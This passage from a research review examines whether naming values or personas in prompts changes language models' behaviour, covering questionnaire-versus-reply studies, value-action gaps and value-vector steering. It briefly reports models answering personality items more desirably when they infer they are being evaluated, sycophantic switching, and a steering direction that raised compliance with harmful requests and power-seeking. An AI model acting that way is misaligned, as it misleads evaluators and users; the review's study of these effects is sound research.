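*Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) cites earlier research with similar results, in which personas explained a sizeable share of the variation in models' survey answers but had little effect on how the models labelled other people's texts.

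### Questionnaire ratings and everyday replies

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, compared models' questionnaire answers with the kind of text users receive. They gave eight open models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families two versions of the PVQ and two Big Five questionnaires. The comparison used 104 real questions from chats with language models and from advice forums and columns, such as whether to invite a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend. Each question had five possible replies.

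In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how close these replies were to their own thinking. A reply counts as expressing benevolence, for example, if people with higher benevolence scores tended to identify with it. Song and colleagues then calculated how probable each reply was as a model's answer, and gave each value a score:

score = average of log P(reply | question)

The average covers the replies that express the value, with equal weight for each question.

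The two PVQ versions ranked a model's ten values similarly, with an average correlation of 0.74. The ranking from the replies correlated with these rankings at only about 0.3. Longer replies are automatically less probable, but the gap remained after the researchers corrected for length. People's questionnaire answers did predict which replies they identified with, so the two measures are not simply unrelated.

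In the replies, scores were no longer consistent between items that measure the same value. If a model has a stable leaning towards benevolence, for example, items that measure benevolence should get similar scores. In the 40-item PVQ, the value an item measures explained 53 per cent of the variation in a model's ratings, compared with 23 per cent for random groupings of the items. In the replies, it explained about 4 per cent, no more than random groupings did.

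The fall from 53 to 4 per cent is less dramatic than it looks, because people's ratings of the same replies were also only weakly structured. Values explained 8.4 per cent of the variation in those ratings, against 2.3 per cent for random groupings. A reply to a question about the cinema expresses many things besides a value. Still, people's ratings showed a faint pattern that was missing from the models' probabilities.

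Song and colleagues suspected that models recognise what a questionnaire item is about. To test this, they showed seven of the models an item with the definition of a value or trait, and asked whether the item measures it. The average F1 score was between 0.69 and 0.83 for the four questionnaires, but 0.09 for the everyday questions and replies. A model can tell from the words "a forgiving nature" that an item measures agreeableness, but the cinema question contains no such clue. Because its training favours kindness, a model that recognises kindness as the topic can rate every such item highly without being any more likely to write a kind reply. *The Personality Trap* (2026) cites related evidence that models' Big Five answers become more socially desirable once they can infer that someone is evaluating them.

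To test this explanation, Song and colleagues rewrote all 84 items of the longer questionnaires. For example, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going when the others have nothing left to say. In the personality questionnaire, the share of variation explained by the trait fell from 49 to 24 per cent, and it fell in all eight models. In the PVQ it fell only from 53 to 43 per cent, and it fell in five models, which could be chance. But the new PVQ items also hid their values less well than the new personality items hid their traits, as the models' recognition score for the PVQ fell only from 0.70 to 0.63. Recognition therefore helps make personality answers consistent, and probably does the same for answers about values.

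Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the effect. In four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the share explained by the value rose from 42 to 61 per cent after tuning with the original PVQ items, but did not rise with the rewritten items.

In the last experiment, Song and colleagues gave seven of the models demographic personas. They compared how each persona shifted the ten values with how the matching demographic group differs from others in the European Social Survey. They measured agreement by the cosine between the shift and the survey difference, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

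| Persona | PVQ-40 | Everyday replies |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.68 | −0.59 |
| Female | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Right-wing | 0.70 | −0.69 |
| Left-wing | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| No university education | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| University education | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Aged 20–39 | 0.95 | −0.26 |
| Aged 80 or over | 0.89 | 0.05 |
| **Average** | 0.60 | −0.03 |

Song and colleagues describe the shifts in the replies as incoherent, but in each of the first three pairs the two cosines are nearly equal with opposite signs. Men and women differ from the average person in roughly opposite directions, so a model whose replies shifted the same way for both would produce this pattern. Perhaps any persona moved the replies in much the same direction.

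The experiment weakens the case for naming values that rests on the PVQ. The value anchors produced convincing PVQ ratings, but a prompt can do that without a matching change in what the model writes to users. None of the personas in the experiment named a value, so it doesn't show that naming one would fail to change replies.

### Choices between actions

In one test in *Knowing But Not Doing*, the researchers told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen-2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 to choose the action that best fits a given value. They wrote 15,000 questions about 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit. Each question offered four actions that stand for different values. The models chose correctly 88.7 per cent of the time on average, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing.

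In a second version, the models had to answer as a person who strongly holds the value. Accuracy fell slightly. Gemini's fell most, by 3.9 per cent on average and by 6.6 per cent for achievement. The paper calls this "role-play resistance", a strong term for such a small drop. In both versions, naming a value largely determined the models' choices.

However, some actions again contain a value's name or something close to it. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5, two of the four models tested, wrote the actions from a list of the ten values. In one question, a separated father wants to take his three-year-old to his new partner's house, where there will be a bouncy castle. One of the four actions is to remind him of the "family traditions and values" that the parents had agreed to uphold. A model can match the word "tradition" to that action without taking the child into account. Still, two human experts who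 tried fifty of the questions were right 91.3 per cent of the time, so the intended values were clear enough to people.

When the prompt named no value, the models' PVQ scores correlated with their choices at 0.32. For 47 people who answered both kinds of question, the correlation was 0.41. A mismatch between professed values and choices therefore occurs in people too.

In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2025) gave models 1,360 everyday dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status. Disclosing it represents values such as honesty, courage and compassion, while keeping quiet represents independence and privacy. Models chose an action from the dilemma alone, then chose again with the values on both sides listed but no instruction about which to follow. Nair and Wang counted how often the decision stayed the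 same.

Across the five families of open models tested, decisions generally stayed the same more often after alignment training, such as instruction tuning, than before it. Llama 3 8B was the exception. In the Llama 3 and Qwen2 families, decisions also stayed the same more often in larger models.

Nair and Wang treat an unchanged decision as agreement between implicit and explicit preferences. For a developer, an unchanged decision means that listing the values made no difference, so on this test labels had less influence on the larger and better-trained models. A capable model may already have recognised that Emma's choice is about honesty and privacy, so the labels added nothing. A model that always picked the first action would also make the same decision with or without labels. The test also gave the models no reason to change their decisions, because each side had respectable values.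 An instruction to favour privacy might have changed many more decisions.

The same models were less consistent when they had to write arguments. Nair and Wang told them to write five, ten or twenty arguments about a dilemma, starting with those that reflect the values they prefer. The order of the arguments correlated only weakly with the preferences implied by the models' choices. So a model's short choices and long answers can suggest different values, even when neither involves a questionnaire.

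### Two student theses on moral profiles

Two bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology tested whether a named moral profile makes a model's statements and actions more consistent with each other. They are minor evidence because they used small models or only one model, and neither has been replicated. Both adapt measures from *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025), which asked models whether they agreed with a value in a given setting and separately had them choose between an action that expresses the value and one that opposes it.

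Shen and colleagues calculated an F1 score that counts matches on disagreement, the rarer answer, so the score can be low even when a model's statements and actions usually match. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.56, although its statement and its action differed in 15 per cent of cases.

Lekkerkerker (2026), in *Evaluating the Value-Action Gap in Small Language Models using Moral Foundations Theory*, gave three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters a profile of six moral concerns, such as care, fairness and loyalty. Each concern was marked HIGH or LOW and came with a short list of related words. Across 616 scenarios, the average distance between statement and action shrank under 41 of the 64 possible profiles in Llama 3.2 1B, 39 in Qwen 2.5 3B and only one in Gemma 2 2B. If the profiles only added noise, the distance would shrink under about half of them, so the Llama and Qwen results are modest. A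 smaller distance also doesn't mean that the model followed its profile, because a statement and an action can match each other without matching the profile.

*Virtue Profiles and Value-Aligned Actions in Language Model Decision-Making* (Schnell, 2026) tested a larger model, Gemma 4 26B, with profiles that scored courage, temperance, justice and wisdom from 1 to 5. Profiles with moderate, balanced scores reduced the average distance between the model's statements and actions by 20.5 per cent, from 1.63 to 1.30 on a six-point scale. The two still pointed in different directions in 29 per cent of cases, as often as before. Schnell concludes that the profiles changed how strongly the model acted on a value but not whether it did.

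The profiles with very low virtue scores are more informative. The published mismatch rates and F1 scores are enough to calculate how often the model agreed with a value and how often it chose an action that supports it.

| Profile | Agrees with the value | Chooses a supporting action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 71% |
| Balanced | 77% | 71% |
| Low virtue | 11% | 71% |

When given a character profile with low virtue scores, the model rejected nearly every value when asked about it, but chose actions that supported those values as often as it did with no profile. *The Personality Illusion* reports a less extreme version of the same pattern. It is surprising that even a weak prompt didn't change the share of supporting actions at all, so someone should repeat the experiment before relying on the result.

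### When the task suits the trait

Naming may look weak in these tests partly because some of the tasks are a poor match for the traits. The card game is the clearest case. Its prompt tells the model to maximise its points, so there is a best number of cards, which doesn't depend on personality. Suppose that 31 cards earn 10 points each and one costs 250 (these figures are invented). After k good cards, the expected gain from turning over another is

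(10 × (31 − k) − 250) / (32 − k)

This is positive for the first six cards and zero for the seventh, so anyone who wants the most points should stop after six or seven. A "goal-oriented" character has even more reason to do so. Stopping earlier would be a sign of caution, which isn't the same as discipline.

The sycophancy task has a similar weakness. A compassionate character might care about the people in the dilemma and so refuse to give in to the user. The persona might also change the model's first answer, but the task only records whether the model switches afterwards.

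Several of the same researchers took up this objection in a later study, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They point out that even in people, broad traits predict particular acts poorly, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. Intentions about a specific act predict it much better, with a correlation of about 0.47. The researchers therefore compared Big Five items with questions about the task itself. A Big Five item might ask whether the model sees itself as cautious, while a question about the task asks whether it intends to turn over cards carefully in this game.

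They tested eleven models on risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias. They measured implicit bias by how models paired social groups with pleasant and unpleasant words. The models answered the questions either earlier in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one. The table gives the correlation between the specific answers and the behaviour. The last column shows how well a model's behaviour in one setting predicted its behaviour in the other.

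| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Behaviour across the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

Across the first three tasks, the specific answers correlated with behaviour at 0.40 in the same conversation, which is within the range for people. The highest correlations for Big Five traits were only 0.06 to 0.07. On implicit bias, models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers. Kocielnik and colleagues had predicted this reversal from research on people, but a developer would be unlikely to call it consistent.

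The objection is therefore partly right, since a measure that fits the task can be linked to behaviour even when broad traits are not. But for sycophancy, the link disappeared when the models could no longer see the questions while doing the task. Their answers to the questions stayed much the same, so it was their behaviour that had changed. Each set of questions described a way of approaching the task, and models tended to adopt the approach they had just evaluated without being told to.

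This makes questionnaires unreliable for predicting sycophancy, but it is encouraging for prompts, because a few sentences about a specific behaviour changed that behaviour without any instruction to follow them. A broad word such as "agreeable" had far less effect on a similar task, though mostly in older models. The two studies differ too much to compare directly, but together they suggest that a developer who wants a model to stand by its judgment should mention disagreement with users, and not just name a trait.

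Kocielnik and colleagues also tried thirty personas, which again changed self-reports more than behaviour. Self-reports varied less between conversations in three quarters of the model-task combinations. Yet the correlation between self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations reached only 0.09 for sycophancy, and for honesty it fell from 0.53 to 0.38. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B had clearly positive correlations across separate conversations, and the personas lowered them in both models. However, the personas were general character descriptions chosen for variety rather than relevance to the four tasks, so they may have matched those tasks as poorly as the Big Five.

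## What naming a value changes inside the model

The personas in the last section mostly changed questionnaire answers more than behaviour. Outputs alone can't show whether a prompt draws on the values a model already expresses or adds something new. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim, Kong and Jo looked for the difference in the models' internal activity. They compared "prompted" expression, where the system message names and defines a value, with "intrinsic" expression, where the system message is empty. Intrinsic expression comes from training, so it corresponds to the unconditioned baseline, not to implicit conditioning by a persona or examples.

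### From activations to a value vector

For each token of a text, a language model keeps a list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that most of the detailed results come from, each list has 3,584 numbers. Researchers treat each list as a point in space, and many concepts seem to correspond roughly to a direction in that space.

Han and colleagues began with 26,334 real user questions that relate to Schwartz's values. The model answered them with an empty system message and again with a message about one value, picked at random from 500 versions of the message. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer expressed the value, and was told to ignore phrases like "I value". On 300 items, it agreed with three human annotators 91.5 per cent of the time.

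For each answer r, the researchers averaged the activations over all its tokens, which gives a(r). They then averaged a(r) over the answers that expressed the value (the set E) and over those that didn't (the set U), and subtracted:

v = (1/|E|) Σ a(r) for r in E − (1/|U|) Σ a(r) for r in U

The result is a value vector. Suppose the lists had two numbers instead of 3,584. If the average is (6, 2) for unprompted answers that express security and (2, 2) for the other unprompted answers, the intrinsic vector is (4, 0). If the corresponding averages for prompted answers are (6, 7) and (3, 3), the prompted vector is (3, 4).

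The prompted vector is the difference between two averages, both taken over answers to a value prompt, so the effect of having the prompt largely cancels out. That leaves the difference between answers that did what the prompt asked and answers that didn't, so the vector likely reflects compliance as well as the value.

The intrinsic vector is impure for a different reason, because it also picks up differences in topic. Without a value in the prompt, whether an answer expresses achievement depends a good deal on the question. In the paper's example, the answer that expresses it is about getting a higher salary, and the one that doesn't is about no longer measuring one's worth by productivity. Averaging over thousands of questions removes the quirks of individual questions, but not a general difference in topic between answers that express achievement and answers that don't.

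### What the two vectors share

To find what is specific to prompting, the researchers subtracted from the prompted vector p the part that lies along the intrinsic vector i:

p − (p·i / i·i) i

In the example, p·i is 12 and i·i is 16, so they would subtract 0.75 × (4, 0) = (3, 0) from p and be left with (0, 4). Swapping p and i gives the part specific to intrinsic expression.

A second method treats the two vectors alike. It finds the direction they most have in common, called the shared axis, and two opposite directions at right angles to it, one towards the intrinsic vector and the other towards the prompted one. Han and colleagues used these three directions to sort the models' neurons. A neuron here is a small unit that adds a fixed list of numbers to the activations, scaled by how active it is. They kept the 15 per cent of neurons that contribute most to the two vectors, and assigned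 each one to a group if its contribution pointed within 30 degrees of that group's direction.

The three groups cover equally wide ranges of directions, so they would be about the same size if neurons contributed in random directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, shared neurons outnumbered each of the other groups at every threshold the researchers tried. Multiplying the output of the shared neurons by seven raised PVQ scores by an average of 1.44 points, compared with 0.86 for the prompted group and 0.39 for the intrinsic group. A value prompt seems to work largely through parts of the model that also express the value unprompted. In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, a milder amplification of any group lowered the average score.

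The shared axes recover Schwartz's circle less clearly than Han and colleagues report. In Qwen2.5-7B, the fit to the circle's four broad groups had an R² of 0.71, compared with 0.56 for random directions. For the ten separate values, the figures were 0.29 and 0.23, and in the other two main models the shared axes were better than random directions by less than 0.01. In an earlier paper, *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation* (2025), the vectors for security and self-direction pointed in similar directions, although these values are opposites on the circle.

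Whether a value's vector reflects how that value relates to others depends on how the vector is obtained. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on twenty values in Qwen3.5-9B. When vectors were obtained by averaging and subtracting, the similarities between them correlated at 0.46 with those the circle predicts, and at 0.24 in the instruction-tuned version. Vectors that were adjusted until the output changed steered the model about as well, but their correlations were close to zero. Making a model express one value therefore doesn't require a vector that reflects how the value relates to others. This fits the finding in *Teaching Values to Machines* that a bare name can steer a model without producing a full value structure.

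### A lead that is mostly in questionnaire ratings

To see what the vectors do, Han and colleagues added them to the activations at one layer while the model answered without a value prompt:

new activations = old activations + αv

They set the strength α to 4 for Qwen2.5-7B, the highest setting that lowered its score on the MMLU exam by less than five points. The table gives the average change in the target value's score across ten values and five languages.

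| Vector added | PVQ ratings (1 to 6) | Free-form answers to PVQ items (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Intrinsic, without its overlap with prompted | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Prompted, without its overlap with intrinsic | +1.62 | +0.52 |

The prompted vector's effect was 27 per cent larger than the intrinsic vector's on the ratings, but only 6 per cent larger when the model answered in its own words and GPT-4o scored the text. In the last row, likewise, the part specific to prompting kept almost three quarters of the prompted vector's effect on ratings but only half of its effect on free text. The part specific to intrinsic expression did nearly as well on free text. The part that prompting adds apparently helps the model more with choosing "very much like me" than with writing an answer that expresses the value.

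Some of the prompted vector's lead may also come from the vectors' lengths, which the steering formula doesn't equalise. In four further models, the prompted vector led by between 0.08 points (Qwen3-14B) and 0.91 points (Gemma 2 9B). In Llama 3.1 8B, the order depended on the steering strength. Based on averages calculated from the published scores, the prompted vector led the intrinsic one by 1.40 to 1.10 at a strength of 2, but trailed it by 0.27 to 0.70 at a strength of 4.

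The vectors affected choices as well as ratings. In the MACHIAVELLI text games, adding the prompted power vector to Qwen2.5-7B raised measured power-seeking by 11.3 per cent, and adding the intrinsic one raised it by 6.6 per cent. Both benevolence vectors lowered it by about 3 per cent. Nie and colleagues had found no consistent change on the same measure after training models to give power less weight.

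### The value's own vocabulary

A model turns its last activations into word probabilities by multiplying them by a fixed table of numbers. Multiplying a value vector by the same table shows which words the vector makes more likely. For achievement, the prompted vector in Qwen2.5-7B raises the probability of "success", "excellence", "goals" and "achievements", while the intrinsic vector raises the probability of "target", "data", "development" and "strategic".

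The contrast is sharper after removing what the prompted and intrinsic vectors share. For tradition, the part specific to prompting favours "traditions", "honoring", "respect" and "heritage", while the part specific to intrinsic expression favours "famous", "tourist", "romantic" and "picturesque". The latter look like words from answers to travel questions, so the broader vocabulary of intrinsic vectors may partly reflect what users happened to ask about.

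Prompting does more than copy the word in the system message. The part of the vector specific to prompting seems to promote the named concept in any language where the model has a word for it. About a fifth of its top words are not English, compared with about 2 per cent for the intrinsic vectors. The list for security includes several Chinese words for safety.

Generated text shows the same tendency. When Han and colleagues steered the model towards achievement in a set of dilemmas, the words that stood out were "achievement", "growth" and "goals" with the prompted vector, and "work", "project" and "high" with the intrinsic one. For the user with the start-up offer, the prompted vector might produce "Security and stability should come first" and the intrinsic one "Ask what happens to your pay if they run out of money", though the advice behind these invented replies could be the same.

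The loss of variety is small. Han and colleagues measured it by dividing the number of different three-word sequences by the total number of sequences. Without an added vector, the ratio was 0.759 for answers to value prompts and 0.792 for unprompted answers of the same average length. With an added vector, it was 0.619 for the prompted vector and 0.654 for the intrinsic one. On a measure that corrects for length, these steered answers hardly differed, at 0.547 and 0.552. Only the part of the prompted vector specific to prompting, added by itself, made the text much more repetitive, with a ratio of 0.343.

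The neurons offer a possible explanation. Han and colleagues ran 50,000 excerpts of web text through each model, collected the ten that activated each neuron most, and had GPT-4o-mini describe what they had in common. In Qwen2.5-7B, neurons specific to prompting tended to respond to definitions and keywords, such as "danger", "warning" and "threat" for the value of security. Neurons specific to intrinsic expression responded to situations where a value matters, such as personal projects and setbacks for achievement.

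These descriptions are the weakest evidence in the paper. Depending on the threshold, only 5 to 9 per cent of the selected neurons were recognisably connected with values. In the published list for Qwen2.5-7B, the three intrinsic neurons for achievement respond to biomedical terms, proper nouns and the formatting of encyclopedia pages. Many of the neurons listed for Llama 3.1 8B respond to words like "the" and "of", and one of its intrinsic neurons for security responds to American football terms. The contrast between keywords and situations fits the vocabulary results, but it is based on selected examples.

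### When the prompt leaves out the name

One small test in the paper compares stated and implied values. Han and colleagues rewrote PVQ items as instructions that avoid a value's name and its usual keywords. The version for achievement describes someone who seeks out difficult tasks and sets "demanding objectives". Like Rozen and colleagues' value anchors, these prompts describe the value fairly directly. Han and colleagues extracted new vectors from them and measured how varied the steered answers were.

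| Measure (higher means more varied) | Intrinsic | Value named | Value described without its name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different three-word sequences | 0.637 | 0.531 | 0.626 |
| The same, corrected for length | 0.682 | 0.556 | 0.655 |
| Unpredictability of three-word sequences | 9.816 | 9.306 | 9.574 |
| Spread of the answers' meanings | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.035 |
| Breadth of the vocabulary the vector favours | 0.313 | 0.141 | 0.159 |

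Leaving out the value's name restored 90 per cent of the lost variety on the first measure, 79 per cent on the second and about half on the next two. Recovery was only about 10 per cent on the last measure, which describes the vector and not the answers. Han and colleagues call these results a "slight recovery" and conclude that narrow wording is a basic property of steering by instruction, but only the last measure supports that conclusion. Much of the repetition in the answers seems to come from putting the value's name and keywords in the prompt. The researchers tested only one model and don't report whether the unnamed descriptions steered it as strongly.

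The nearest evidence on how stated and implied prompts work inside a model concerns simple tasks instead of values. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks such as naming a country's capital, either through an instruction or through examples. They looked for the attention heads (the components that carry information between tokens) that contributed most to correct answers. The top twenty heads for instructions and the top twenty for examples had seven in common in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. The larger model has 1,024 heads, so chance alone would produce an average overlap of less than one.

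Instructions and examples thus shared some components but relied mostly on different ones. Davidson and colleagues also found that the internal effect of instructions transferred better in instruction-tuned models, while the effect of examples was already strong without instruction tuning. If values work the same way, a model could be good at following a stated value but poor at inferring one from a completed questionnaire, as three of the seven models in *Teaching Values to Machines* were. No experiment has yet tested this explanation on values.

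### A direction common to all ten values

Subtracting the intrinsic vector from the prompted one leaves what prompting adds for that value. If prompting only strengthened each value separately, these ten differences would have little in common. In fact they point in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.476 between pairs. For ten vectors of equal length, the share of their total squared length that lies along their average direction is then

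(1 + 9 × 0.476) / 10 = 0.53

Han and colleagues report figures between 48 and 68 per cent, so roughly half of what a value prompt adds is the same whether it names power or benevolence.

They interpret this common part as a general tendency to follow instructions. Adding the common part to the activations made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. In a translation test that specified a person's gender, adding it raised accuracy from 40 to 45 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 46 to 52 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B.

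Steering along the common direction did not help with every kind of instruction. On a test of simple formal requirements, such as including a keyword or using a given format, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 28.5 to 30.4 per cent, but Llama fell from 30.3 to 14.6 and Qwen2.5-1.5B from 20.9 to 9.6. Han and colleagues suggest that the direction can't add skills a model lacks, but that doesn't explain why two models lost about half of their successes. Strong steering may have damaged their output. The common direction does seem related to compliance, partly because of how the researchers computed the prompted vectors, but its effects are narrower than "following instructions in general".

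### More of the value, or more of its words

These results suggest three ways naming a value could make a model express it more often. The prompt may activate the representation of the value that the model already uses unprompted, make words associated with the value more likely, and strengthen a tendency to comply that depends little on which value is named. The third could matter in Abbo and Belpaeme's experiment, since only one of their two prompts told the model to align its response with anything.

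The evidence for all three comes mainly from Qwen2.5-7B and two other small open models, with some checks on models of up to 32 billion parameters. Nobody has examined Wizard-Vicuna or the largest current models this way. The prompts defined the value as well as naming it, so the results don't isolate the effect of the name. A vector that reproduces a prompt's effect also doesn't necessarily show how the prompt works. In *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), different training methods produced vectors that had little in common, yet brought the model's activations close to those a prompt produces.

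The measured rise of 27 points in the dialogue experiment may be larger than the true rise because of the change in vocabulary. If naming a value makes value words more common, and those words make the detector more likely to report the value, then s and f in the earlier formula, s·p + f·(1 − p), both rise along with the true rate p. This is an inference, because no one has checked the detector's errors separately for the two prompts.

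Suppose that naming security raises the true rate from 40 to 50 per cent. Suppose also that the extra value words raise s, the share of real cases recognised, from 0.8 to 0.9, and f, the share of other replies wrongly counted, from 0.3 to 0.5. The measured rate goes from 0.32 + 0.18 = 50 per cent to 0.45 + 0.25 = 70 per cent, which doubles the apparent gain. (These figures are invented.)

There is some evidence that relying on single words helps a classifier label the detector's training data. When Qiu and colleagues trained classifiers on those data, fastText, which relies mainly on which words occur, got 58 per cent of the labels right, and BERT, a language model that takes account of context, got 61 per cent. Context does contribute something, since BERT's advantage was larger on the situations that support a value, with an F1 score of 0.51 against 0.43. The detector is also a newer model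 than BERT and may use context better.

An experimenter could settle this by removing the value's name and its synonyms from each reply without changing the advice, having people confirm that the advice is the same, and running the detector again. If the rate fell much more under the value prompt than under the baseline, part of the original gain came from vocabulary.
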